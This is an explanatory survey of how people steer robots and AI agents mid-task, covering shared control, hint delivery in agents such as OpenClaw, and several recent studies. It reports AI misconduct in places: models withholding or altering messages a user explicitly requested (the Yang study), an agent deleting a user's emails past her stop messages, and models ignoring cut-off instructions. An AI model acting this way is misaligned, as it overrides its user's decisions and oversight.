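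Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, tested a situation similar to the cup-and-canteen case. Eighteen participants used a joystick to guide a robot arm to an object that stood behind and between two others. One of the assistance systems had only the two front objects in its list of possible goals, so it always predicted a wrong goal with high confidence. The arm went back and forth between those two objects while the participants pushed towards the third. One participant said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" and believed the task was impossible.

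On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their frustration at 5.3 with this system and 1.6 with no assistance, and none of them preferred the system. Frustration was only 2.1 with a third system, which used a camera on the gripper to find all the objects itself. The robot's list of goals therefore mattered a great deal, much as missing features affected the obedience of Milli and colleagues' simulated robots. Even so, 38% of participants preferred to do this task without help, and three of the 18 preferred manual control in every task they tried.

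### Caps and yielding weights

Belsare and colleagues capped the robot's weight at 0.8 so that the person would always have some control. The cap alone doesn't pass the cup-and-canteen test, since at that weight the arm still goes right at 0.6. A cap would have to be below 0.5 to guarantee that a full push beats an equal and opposite command from the robot. The 0.8 cap does guarantee that a push at right angles to the robot's motion moves the arm at a fifth of the usual speed. Belsare and colleagues credit the cap with making it possible for the person to overcome the robot at all, and only one attempt at the task with the misinformed system failed.

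The way their design calculates the robot's confidence in an object probably helped too. Confidence is 0.3 times a measure of agreement with the person's command, which runs from −1 to 1, plus 0.7 times a measure of closeness, which is at most 1. When the hand is right next to an object, confidence is 1.0 if the person is pushing towards it and 0.4 if they are pushing directly away. Pushing away therefore lowers the weight given to the robot as well as opposing its motion.

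Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, go much further in this direction. They designed their system for collecting corrections with which to retrain a robot, not for everyday assistance, but the arbitration rule could serve either purpose. While the person is giving input, the robot's weight moves towards a target:

α = f(S, M) × f(C, M), where f(w, M) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(w − M − 0.5)))

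S is how similar the two commands are in direction, from 1 (the same) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). C is the robot's confidence, based on how closely the scene resembles its training data. M is how hard the person pushes, from 0 to 1. The robot's command gets less weight when the two commands disagree, when the scene is unfamiliar, and when the person pushes hard.

In the cup-and-canteen case, S is −1 and M is 1, so the target weight is almost zero even if the robot is completely confident. A push at a fifth of full strength gives the same result. To prevent jerks, the robot averages the target with its previous weight at each time step. If the arm was moving autonomously before the push, the weight falls from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06. The arm stops at the first step and then moves left at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.88 of full speed, so the rule passes the test.

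Smith and colleagues also measured how quickly the arm followed people's commands in a simulated coffee-making task. The median time for the arm to come within 20% of the commanded direction and speed was 0.20 seconds with their rule, 0.15 seconds when the person took over completely, and 1.15 seconds with the weight fixed at 0.5.

Under this rule, the person almost overrides the robot when the two are opposed, and they share control only when they roughly agree. If the person pushes at a fifth of full strength in the direction a confident robot is already going, the robot keeps a weight of about 0.91. If the push is 45 degrees off that direction, the robot keeps about half. In a study with 14 novices, the robot's weight averaged 0.57 while they intervened. They finished sooner than when they took over completely, but didn't rate the system as clearly better or less work.

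A robot that yields like this can't protect people from their own mistakes, because it yields as readily to an accidental push as to a deliberate one. The rule changes how much the person and the robot each contribute to the motion but not the robot's policy, so the robot doesn't learn from the correction. When the person lets go, the arm may turn back towards the canteen, unless the push has moved it to a position from which the policy would choose the cup.

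How much control the person has could also depend on the situation. In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) trained a system to give the person more weight at decision points, where the robot's planned motions towards different goals diverge. If there is a cup on the left and a canteen on the right, the plans point in opposite directions, so the person decides. But if the cup is missing from the robot's list of goals and every listed goal is to the right, the plans will all point the same way and the robot will take more control, even if the person wants the cup. The system was tested only on simulated users.

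Maeda tried a simpler arrangement: the robot pauses its own motion whenever the person gives input, then continues from wherever the person leaves it. This also passes the test, but the person and the robot are trading control instead of sharing it.

### Helping before the goal is clear

These rules all determine what to do when the robot has guessed wrong. Javdani and colleagues tried to make the robot rely less on a single guess. Their robot keeps a probability for each object the person might want and chooses the motion that is best on average across them. Like the agents that treat suggestions as evidence, it plans with a POMDP, but the hidden part of the state is the person's goal, and the observations are their joystick commands.

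Solving this exactly would take too much computation, so the robot uses a shortcut called hindsight optimization. It plans as though it will learn the true goal right after its next action:

Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, a, u)

The sum runs over the goals g, and b(g) is the probability of each. Q_g is the expected cost of taking action a now, from position x, and then heading for g in the best possible way. It includes a penalty for departing from the person's command u, equal to the squared difference between u and the robot's action. The robot moves in the direction that reduces the sum.

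Suppose two objects stand side by side some distance in front of the robot's hand, and each has a 0.5 probability of being the person's goal. Moving left brings the hand closer to one object but further from the other, so the two effects cancel out. Moving forward brings it closer to both, so the robot does that and leaves the choice between left and right to the person. A blending system would do nothing at this point because it has no confidence in either goal.

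If this robot wrongly gave the canteen a probability of 0.9, it would still pull to the right. Each push to the left would lower that probability, and the sideways pull would stop once the two goals were equally likely. Whether the arm drifts right in the meantime depends on the size of the penalty. The method also assumes that the person's goal is on the list, so it too would have failed with the hidden object in Belsare's experiment.

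### Faster, but not better liked

In a study of ten people, nine men and one woman, Javdani and colleagues compared their method with blending. All the participants had experience in robotics, but none had used the system before. The two methods predicted the goal the same way and differed only in how they assisted.

Each participant used both methods to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup from a table. One joystick moved the hand horizontally, the other raised and lowered it, and a button closed the fingers. The participants first practiced without assistance, then picked up each object once with each method. In the recorded trials, they again picked up each object once with each method, with the objects in random order. Half of the participants started with blending. They knew the methods only as "method1" and "method2", but the difference was obvious because only the new method began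 to move the arm right away. The researchers discarded failed grasps, two for each method, and had the participants try again.

The new method was faster (F(1,9) = 12.98, p = 0.006) and needed less joystick input (F(1,9) = 7.76, p = 0.021). The advantage was largest in the trials that took longest with blending.

The participants didn't like the new method better, although it was clearly faster. Asked whether they would like to use each system, they gave blending an average of 4.9 out of 7 and the new method 4.1. Asked which they preferred, on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for the new method, they averaged 2.9. With ten people, neither result was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that people prefer blending. The lack of a clear preference for the faster method surprised Javdani and colleagues, because earlier studies had found that people were more satisfied when they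 finished sooner, even if they had less control.

The participants knew they were faster. One said so and added, "However, I still don't like feeling it has a mind" of its own. They reported feeling more in control with blending. The gap between the methods was smaller when they rated whether the robot did what they wanted, so some people apparently missed making the movements themselves even when the robot made the right ones. Others said that it moved unexpectedly and that they had to compensate.

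Joystick recordings show that some participants who liked the new method let the robot do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object. One never gave input along one axis because the robot always went the right way by itself. Participants who preferred blending often pushed against the robot when using the new method, which suggests that it was taking a different route from the one they had in mind. The robot's cost function was very simple and didn't account for collisions, so a better one might have caused fewer of these conflicts. Practice might also have helped, since one participant began to slightly prefer the new method after learning how it behaved.

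The task also seems to matter. In the longer 2017 paper, Javdani and colleagues added a harder test in which people used a two-axis joystick to bring a fork to a bite of food. The comparison system waited until it was confident about one goal, which took an average of 29.4 seconds, and assisted only 31% of the time. The new method turned the fork and moved it towards all the bites from the start. People preferred it for this task and described the early help as the most useful part. They may have minded losing control less because the work they gave up was tedious.

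### Biasing a learned motion

Many newer robots learn a policy from recordings of people doing tasks, without a list of goals. This is often a diffusion policy, which starts with a random path and removes the noise in steps until the path resembles the recorded motions. Different random starts can lead to different plausible motions, such as reaching for the left bowl or the right one.

A person can influence which of these motions the policy produces. In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the person does this without changing the policy, by clicking on a point in the camera image, sketching a path, or pushing the arm by hand. The software scores how far a path is from the click or sketch. In guided diffusion, it shifts the path slightly towards a better score at every noise-removal step, and a setting called the guide ratio determines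 how much.

If the guidance is too strong, it produces a path unlike any in the training data, and the robot is likely to fail. Wang and colleagues therefore developed a variant called stochastic sampling, which makes several small adjustments at each noise level. It favors motions that fit the person's input and are also likely under the policy. They tested the methods in a toy kitchen, where a robot had learned to put a bowl in a microwave or a sink and people tried to switch it from one skill to another.

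| Method | Did what the person intended | Carried out the motion successfully | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Click, guided diffusion | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Click, stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Pushing the arm by hand | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Pushing the arm changed the robot's behavior most reliably but was the least useful input. It often left the arm in a pose that was new to the policy, and the robot then failed at the task the person had chosen. People got what they wanted less often by pushing the arm than by leaving it alone. Only the clicks with stochastic sampling did clearly better than no steering.

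The timing of the guidance matters too. In a simulated block-stacking task, guidance at every noise-removal step made the robot choose the intended block 86% of the time, but only 15% of the movements succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched the guidance off halfway through the steps, the robot still chose the intended block 83% of the time, and the success rate rose to 84%. The early steps set the rough path, and the later ones fill in details that the policy handles better than the person.

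If a robot has learned only to go right, a person who clicks on the left still can't reliably make it go left. Guided diffusion may produce an incoherent path when the guidance is strong, while stochastic sampling settles on the nearest motion the policy has learned. The training data then limits the person's influence, as a high α does in blending.

*RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a second, smaller model to turn a sketch, a point or a rough direction into a complete draft of the motion. The main policy then refines the draft by adding noise and removing it. With no added noise, the robot carries out the draft unchanged, while the maximum amount erases the draft and leaves the policy to act alone. The system starts with little noise and adds more each time the robot replans, so the person's influence is strong at first and then fades.

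The test task was to take bread from a bowl and put it into a pot or one of two toaster slots. Three policies had each learned all three versions under the same written instruction, so the instruction didn't specify which one to do. The robot moved in the direction the person had indicated after at least 97% of interventions. Average task progress rose from 59.6% to between 72% and 90% with the best policy, depending on the target, and from about 46% to between 52% and 71% with the other two. Following a direction was evidently much easier for the robot than finishing the task. People intervened between two and five times per attempt on average, partly because the influence of each intervention fades. In a small test, six first-time users with five minutes of instruction made about as much progress as experienced users, but they intervened more often.

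### Turning a phrase into motion

Speech leaves the hands free and can express things that a joystick can't, such as "use the smaller one". Researchers have tried several ways to translate such phrases into something the robot can carry out.

In LILAC (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023), the person holds a joystick throughout, and a phrase such as "to the right" changes what the joystick's axes do. In *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), one part of the robot's software issues short commands in words and another carries them out. A spoken correction temporarily replaces the current command, and the robot can later learn from these corrections. Both need a model trained to respond to such language.

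Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, wanted to correct robots without such training. They work with vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A person watches a failed attempt and writes one sentence about it. A language model converts each clause into a direction of movement, a size and a time window. For example, a request for the arm to go further down between one and two seconds into the attempt becomes a downward shift of size "more" during that second. "Slightly" means 30 to 50% of the largest step the controller allows, "more" means 50 to 80%, and "much" means 80 to 100%. The software adds this shift to the robot's own movements during the time window, gradually increasing and then reducing it.

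"A bit to the left" would therefore become a sideways shift of 30 to 50% of the maximum for about a second. Unlike in blending, the robot's command keeps its full weight. If the arm is moving right at full speed, a single clause can at most stop it. The sentence comes after the failure and takes effect on the next attempt, so this steering is slower than speaking to a robot as it moves.

| Test | Success without correction | Success with correction |
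|---|---|---|
| Real arm, moved base, familiar object (each of two conditions) | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Real arm, moved base, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Real arm, folding a shirt or stacking boxes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Simulation, tasks from training | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Simulation, new tasks | 27.1% | 34.4% |

The results on the real arm are more convincing than those from simulation because Kwon and colleagues applied the correction in every trial. In the simulations, they retried only the failed attempts and didn't measure how many would have succeeded on a second try without a correction. When they did apply one correction to all 50 attempts at a microwave task, it turned five of the nine failures into successes but eight of the 41 successes into failures. They also wrote all the corrections themselves, so it isn't clear how well other people would judge the size and timing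 of a correction.

The method works only when the robot has the right target and plan but moves too far, not far enough, too hard or too weakly. This was the problem for 22 to 23% of the instructions that two VLA models failed in simulation. In most of the others, the robot misunderstood the instruction or picked the wrong object. A person can't indicate "the other bowl" by shifting the robot's movements, so the method doesn't help with the cup and the canteen either, and the plan itself has to be corrected. In *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026), a robot chose correctly in all eight trials at first, and in six of eight after someone corrected the choice, for example by asking for a different tool size.

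A simpler method would be to add the correction to the VLA model's written instruction and let the model choose its actions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested this on five models in simulation. They reran failed attempts with a correction that another AI model had written after watching the failure. For comparison, they also reran the same attempts with an inverted correction (such as right instead of left) and with no correction but a new random seed.

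For the three general-purpose models, 12.8% of the failed attempts succeeded with the correction, 11.8% with the inverted correction and 28.2% with a plain retry. The plain retry had an advantage because the corrected runs kept the random seed that had led to the failure. But the correction and its inverse had similar success rates, which suggests that the models made little use of the correction's content. Giving the models a new instruction at every check, whether or not anything had gone wrong, lowered their success rate from 69.4% to 56.5%.

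Park and colleagues suspect the training data, which pairs each whole recording with a single instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", however many movements the recording contains. When they retrained models with descriptions of each segment, the robots moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84% of attempts, up from about 53%, where chance would give 50%. Task success didn't consistently improve. None of the models could reliably follow instructions that the task depended on, such as which way to go around a transparent barrier.

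## Written hints to a software agent in mid-task

Agents that browse the web or write code ought to be easier to steer with words than robots are. They run on language models and get all their instructions as text, so a hint is just more text. But the software around the model determines when the hint reaches it, and the model can't act on the hint before then.

### From the keyboard to the model

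Suppose an agent is tidying up someone's travel bookings and has decided to cancel three old hotel reservations when the person types "keep the Porto one". According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the software holds the hint until the next step boundary, then adds it to the conversation after the results of the latest tool calls. The model then reads its standing instructions, the original request, its own earlier steps, the latest results and finally the hint.

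Whether the hint saves the Porto booking depends on how OpenClaw runs the three cancellations. If it runs them one after another and the hint arrives during the first, it skips the other two and tells the model it skipped them to process an incoming message. If it runs them in parallel, all three start together and the model receives the hint only after the bookings are cancelled. Even in a sequence, OpenClaw starts the first call without checking for messages, so if Porto is first on the list, a hint that arrives just before the call starts is too late.

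OpenClaw's web interface has a partial remedy, a "Send now" link below the waiting message. Clicking it interrupts the running tools without ending the job. The model then reads the hint, along with a note that the user interrupted the tools. The link appears only for tools that can stop safely.

Once the model has the hint, its next action depends on its training and on everything else in the conversation. No arbitration weight or trust setting determines how much the hint counts.

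The person can't easily tell whether the agent has read a hint. OpenClaw warns that a message may appear in the chat, or be acknowledged, before the running agent has read it. OpenClaw has less control over delivery when it runs other companies' agents. With OpenAI's coding agent Codex, OpenClaw collects messages for a short quiet period and sends them in one batch, which Codex reads between calls to its model. With Anthropic's Claude, which OpenClaw can run locally as a command-line program, OpenClaw waits for Claude to acknowledge the message. Claude's scheduling then determines whether the text joins the current answer or starts another one. Neither agent stops a running tool to read a hint.

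In a group chat, the hint may come from someone other than the person who gave the agent its task. If Alice starts a job and Bob sends a hint, OpenClaw by default adds it to Alice's job, which keeps Alice's permissions. Bob can therefore influence actions that he would not have permission to take himself. If an operator switches this default off, Bob's message waits and then starts a separate job under his own name.

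### Now, later or stop

OpenClaw has four settings that determine whether the same message changes the work in progress, is held until that work is over, or ends it. In the table, a "run" is everything the agent does between receiving a request and giving its final answer.

| Setting | When the model reads the message | What happens to the current run |
|---|---|---|
| Steer (default) | Before the next call to the model | Continues, with the message taken into account |
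| Followup | After the run ends | Finishes as planned |
| Collect | After the run ends, combined with other waiting messages where possible | Finishes as planned |
| Interrupt | At the start of a new run | Ends at once |

Only the first setting softly steers the current run. "Interrupt" overrides that run, and the two middle settings don't affect it, although the message still shapes the next one.

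Products differ in how they handle a message sent mid-task. Replit, a service for building apps with an agent, sends the message to the active run unless the user chooses to queue it, according to Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages*. GitHub's toolkit for building agents on its Copilot assistant queues messages by default, and GitHub's *Steering and queueing* describes steering as "best-effort". If someone types "use the blue logo" while an agent is building a page with a red one, Replit's agent may switch to the blue logo during the run, while an agent built with GitHub's toolkit may finish the whole page with the red logo and then start again. Waiting is harmless if the message adds a new task, such as "then book a hotel as well", but it is worse for a correction because the agent keeps working from the mistake.

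### The stages of uptake

Uptake, the process of turning a delivered hint into later actions that correctly reflect it, takes several steps. Suppose an agent has put a two-night hotel stay in a shopping basket, and the traveler writes "I'm staying until Sunday". The agent first has to notice the message and treat it as something to deal with. It then has to work out that the checkout date moves from Friday to Sunday, change its plan to look for four nights, and remove the two-night room from the basket. It also has to remember the change an hour later, when it books the flight home.

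An agent can fail at any of these points and still reply "Got it, Sunday!" The reply shows that the model noticed the message and perhaps understood it, but only the basket and the flight show whether the agent did the rest. The agent can't do any of these things if the software never delivers the message.

### Changing the request on a website

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, measured uptake with InterruptBench, a set of tests for agents that work on websites. It uses 165 existing tasks on working copies of a forum, a code-hosting service, a map, an online shop and a shop's back office. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the request to introduce a flaw, then wrote a user message correcting it. The message could be an addition that supplied a missing detail, a revision that corrected a mistake, or a retraction that dropped a requirement. The researchers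 checked the messages by hand. The flawed request and the message together always amounted to the original task, so the original answer key still applied.

They first let each agent carry out the flawed request to the end and counted its actions. Then they replayed the run up to 60% of that length, inserted the message, and let the agent continue. If the first run took 20 actions, the message came after the twelfth.

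Zou and colleagues also scored the first run against the corrected request, as a baseline for how often the agent would have succeeded without the hint. The table gives the success rates without and with the hint, calculated from their counts of successful and failed tasks.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
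| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

(For additions, the paper's text puts Mistral at about 23% after 30 further actions, slightly above what its own counts give.)

Opus succeeded about equally often after all three kinds of hint, but it gained only 22 percentage points over the baseline after a retraction, compared with 52 after a revision. The baselines differ because an agent with a superfluous requirement often gets the right answer without a hint, while an agent with the wrong date or product almost never does. Nearly all the successes after a revision therefore depend on the hint.

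Agents that adapted did so quickly. With additions, Opus reached about 50% after ten further actions and gained only five more points in the next 20.

Web agents fail for many reasons, such as misreading a page or clicking the wrong button, so the results don't show that Opus ignored 45% of the additions. The baseline measures only how agents do without the missing detail. A run with the complete request from the start would have shown how much of the shortfall came from getting part of it late.

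A hint occasionally spoiled a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Depending on the model, this happened in one to five of the 165 tasks with additions, none to two with revisions, and five to ten with retractions. Zou and colleagues say the agents failed because they couldn't reconcile the new information with their plan. In the four tasks where an addition spoiled a success for Sonnet, the agent took about 22 more actions on average than without the hint, which fits that explanation. Some of the other failures may be chance, since a language model can fail on a second attempt at a task even without an interruption.

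Hints increase an agent's thinking more than its number of actions. Added hints changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model, but Haiku wrote about 1,700 more tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, on top of 3,900. Opus wrote only 138 more. For most models, the increase was larger when the agent failed both with and without the hint.

#### Early and late hints

Zou and colleagues also tried giving the hint 20%, 40% and 80% of the way through the run. Opus did worst with the earliest hint, at 47%, and best with the latest, at 57%. Sonnet fell from 47% with the earliest hint to 42% with the latest. They conclude that the strongest models make good use of their earlier work, while smaller ones keep relying on outdated assumptions.

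The evidence for the smaller models is shaky, though. From the 40% point on, Haiku's listed scores are identical to DeepSeek's on every website, and Mistral's scores at 80% are identical to Qwen3's. Haiku's listed score at 60% is 28%, while the main results put it at 37 or 38%. Someone probably copied the wrong rows. Qwen3's own scores fall, but only from 32% to 28%.

#### Several hints in a row

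In another test, the request had several flaws of different kinds, and the user sent up to three messages.

| Model | No hint | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 21% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 15% | 33% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 19% | 33% | 39% |
| Qwen3 | 4% | 12% | 19% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5% | 12% | 21% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3% | 12% | 13% | 14% |

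Success was bound to rise somewhat, because each message supplied something the agent needed, yet Mistral gained almost nothing from the second and third messages. Zou and colleagues also cite DeepSeek's drop from 21.2% to 20.6% after the third message as a sign that later hints can interfere with earlier ones, but that drop is a single task out of 165.

#### The old starting point

One example shows an agent failing to undo earlier work. The user asks how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent opens the map, enters the city's downtown as the starting point and requests a route. The user then adds that they are starting from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old address in the "From" box and reports times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it replaces the address and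 recalculates both routes before answering.

An agent can undo a mistake on a map website in a few clicks. The benchmark's websites are copies, so nothing an agent does there costs anybody money. On a real website, an agent that had bought a non-refundable ticket could notice, interpret and remember a hint perfectly and still be unable to undo the purchase.

All six models date from 2025. Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro may well do better, but no InterruptBench scores for them seem to be public. The 2025 results are more useful for showing where agents fail to act on hints than for estimating how often they fail now.

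### New facts in the middle of a thought

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering or calling a tool. The agents above read hints only between these stretches of reasoning. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a message arrives during the reasoning. One of their models could spend more than six minutes on a coding problem, long enough for a user to spot a mistake and want to correct it.

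Researchers altered math and programming problems, for example by changing a number, and let a model start reasoning. After 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the reasoning it would normally need, they inserted a correction that restored the original problem. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, three fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. The makers of the leading commercial models don't let outsiders insert text partway through a model's reasoning.

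Late corrections lowered accuracy by up to 60%. A frequent cause was what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model notices the correction but doesn't believe it. In one programming problem, a jury scored bands from 0 to y, and the correction changed this to 1 to y. The model alternated between the two versions, although its instructions told it to expect updates from the user. When the correction came 30% of the way through, about 80% of the resulting errors involved self-doubt. GPT-OSS showed very little self-doubt.

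After the correction, the researchers added a few sentences written as if by the model, saying it had verified that the update came from the user and would now revise its reasoning. This eliminated the loss of accuracy on the two easier sets of math problems and reduced it on competition math and programming. A paraphrase of the added sentences worked about equally well. The model hadn't verified anything, so the same technique would presumably make it trust a false correction from somebody else.

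The placement of the message also mattered. A conversation with a language model is divided into turns, each belonging to the user or the assistant. Wu and colleagues usually put the correction in the assistant's turn, partway through its reasoning. They also tried ending the reasoning and putting the correction in a new user turn, as a chat program would. This worked better than an unexplained correction inside the reasoning, but slightly worse than one with the added sentences. The gap was widest for Magistral on the easier math problems. Formatting may explain part of it, because Qwen3 and Magistral often had trouble with the required structure after a new user turn.

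Telling a model to hurry can also backfire. On harder problems, a request to answer faster sometimes made Qwen3 and GPT-OSS stop reasoning almost immediately and give a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. When the researchers cut off the reasoning and demanded an answer, models sometimes kept reasoning inside the answer, which made the answer up to ten times as long. In programming tasks, they put this reasoning in code comments.

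Wu and colleagues studied models answering single questions rather than agents using tools, and larger models may handle corrections better. The smallest model they tried, a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, did much worse with corrections than the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions. The results still suggest a reason to deliver hints at step boundaries, where they arrive as messages from the user rather than as sudden contradictions in the model's own reasoning.

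### When earlier conversation outweighs the latest instruction

A model can also recognize that a user has changed their mind and still not comply with the new request. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. In one version of the conversation, the executive was sure the removal was right. In the second, the executive wavered but kept returning to that view, and in the third, the executive came to regret the decision. The executive then reversed course, asking for an email offering Alex the job back after the first two versions and for an announcement that the company would look for someone else after the third. Each model went through each version 15 times.

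| Model | Wrote the requested message |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 of 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 |

Yang gave the same two requests to five of the models (all but Gemini) in a new chat, without the earlier conversation, and they wrote the message in all 130 attempts. With that conversation present, Claude failed to deliver the message 41 times. In 38 of those cases, it held the message back and asked the executive to explain or reconsider, rather than refusing outright. Kimi refused outright in 17 of its 19 failures.

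Counting delivered messages makes some models look more obedient than they were. DeepSeek made unrequested changes in 29 of its 44 messages, mostly by adding apologies, self-blame or conciliatory language.

These models had no trouble noticing or interpreting the new instruction. When the executive later asked whether there was anything else they should hear, the models gave a view based on the earlier conversation in 268 of 270 cases. GPT-5.5 did so every time, even though it had written every message as requested, so a model can have an objection without acting on it. The models that withheld the message failed to change the plan. They behaved a little like the robot in Milli and colleagues' proof, which follows fewer orders as it becomes surer of what a person wants.

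The ranking didn't hold in a second scenario. A founder spent ten rounds discussing how to take a company public, decided during the conversation to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. In 45 cases the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that announced a pause, a delay or a plan to resume later. GPT-5.4, tested in place of GPT-5.5, wrote 13 such emails and withheld two, so it never did what the founder asked.

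A model has some reason to question a sudden reversal of a major decision, as a good human assistant might. But the models could object and still write the message, and Yang counted that as delivery in the first scenario. An email that tells the board something the founder didn't decide is much harder to defend.

People may send a message even when an assistant has changed what they asked it to say. In an experiment with 360 participants, people who had publicly backed a startup asked a scripted assistant for a letter canceling their investment. In one group of 60, the assistant instead wrote a letter suspending the investment. Three quarters sent it, including 11 people who reported that they still wanted to cancel. When the assistant resisted openly, fewer people sent any letter, but the letters they sent matched their decision.

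Yang tested chat assistants on two invented business decisions, so the percentages may not apply to agents that use tools. The mechanism could still matter more for agents, because an agent that has worked for hours towards one goal has a long record of what the person used to want.

### The OpenClaw email case

In Summer Yue's case from February 2026, the agent lost an instruction and then continued despite several requests to stop. News summaries tend to treat these as a single problem.

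Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (reposted in Willison, 2026). The agent noticed, understood and followed this constraint on her test inbox, but forgot it when her much larger real inbox triggered compaction.

Forgetting a ban on acting doesn't fully explain why an agent starts deleting everything. Another user suggested that Yue had other instructions telling the agent to be proactive. She replied that she had already deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. In her screenshot, the agent refers to a list of emails to keep, so it apparently still had some details of the task after losing the most important one, the ban on acting.

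The screenshot, which Willison describes, also shows the times of her messages. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued to run commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes this as an agent ignoring Yue's commands, but it is doubtful that the model had read them. OpenClaw added the wording of two of her three stop messages to its list of stop commands only after the incident. The wording of the other message, sent at 6:02, is also on the current list and was probably added at the same time. When Yue sent the three messages, the software most likely treated them all as ordinary messages.

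At the time, OpenClaw didn't deliver ordinary messages to a running agent by default. A copy of its queue documentation that the project openskynet stored in April 2026 still gives the default as "collect", which holds messages until the run has ended. Unless Yue had changed the setting, the model would have received "STOP OPENCLAW" only after it had finished with the inbox, and the stop messages would have failed because they weren't delivered in time. Her settings aren't public, so this is an inference, but it fits the documentation and the screenshot better than the explanation that the model received three orders to stop and carried on.

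By May, OpenClaw had made "steer" the default, but that alone might not have saved the emails. If the loop ran inside a single tool call, as the comment suggests, the agent would not have received a steered message until the loop finished.

The number of emails Yue lost is also unclear. The OECD entry puts it in the hundreds, but its summary is AI-generated, and the AI Incident Database records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

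Today any of her three stop messages would abort the run if she sent it by itself. OpenClaw now warns users that any other request to stop in ordinary language, whether queued or steered, doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped.

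## Bounded choices: questions, menus and plans

A written hint can come too late because the agent keeps working while the person types. With a bounded choice, the agent stops and asks, so it gets the answer before its next action. But the person can respond only to what the agent has asked.

### What an answer can express

Bounded choices differ mainly in how much they let a person express. Suppose the booking agent has found some flights to Lisbon and needs a decision.

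| Form | What the agent shows | What the person can express | What they can't express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Pay €280 for the 11:30 direct flight?" | Whether this flight is acceptable | What is wrong with it, or what would be better |
| One of several options | Flights at 7:00, 11:30 and 18:00 | Which of the three they like best | That none of them will do, or that the date is wrong |
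| Options plus free text | The three flights and an empty box | Anything they think of | A wish for something they don't know exists, such as a night train |
| Edit to a plan | "Book flight, book hotel, order taxi" | Which steps to take, and in what order | Anything the plan has no line for, such as how far the budget could stretch |

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among four options carries at most two. A sentence can carry far more, but the agent is much less likely to misread a choice from a list. "The 11:30 flight" leaves less room for interpretation than "something not too early". People can also choose from a short list quickly on a phone, and the list may include a flight they would never have thought to ask for.

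### Deciding when to ask

An agent that never asks questions will sometimes guess wrong, but asking about everything saves the user little work. Having the language model state whether it is certain is simple but unreliable, because models are often confident when they are wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method that makes better use of the model's confidence. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns unreliable confidence figures into a set of answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability.

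Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has two bowls, one plastic and one metal. A language model first writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then has to pick a letter, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. (Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences works badly because they depend on sentence length.) The robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose among those it kept.

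#### A small calibration by hand

The threshold comes from example tasks for which somebody has already marked the right option. For each example, the software calculates a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly. With N examples and an acceptable failure rate of ε, it sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position

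(N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

The threshold is 1 minus that score.

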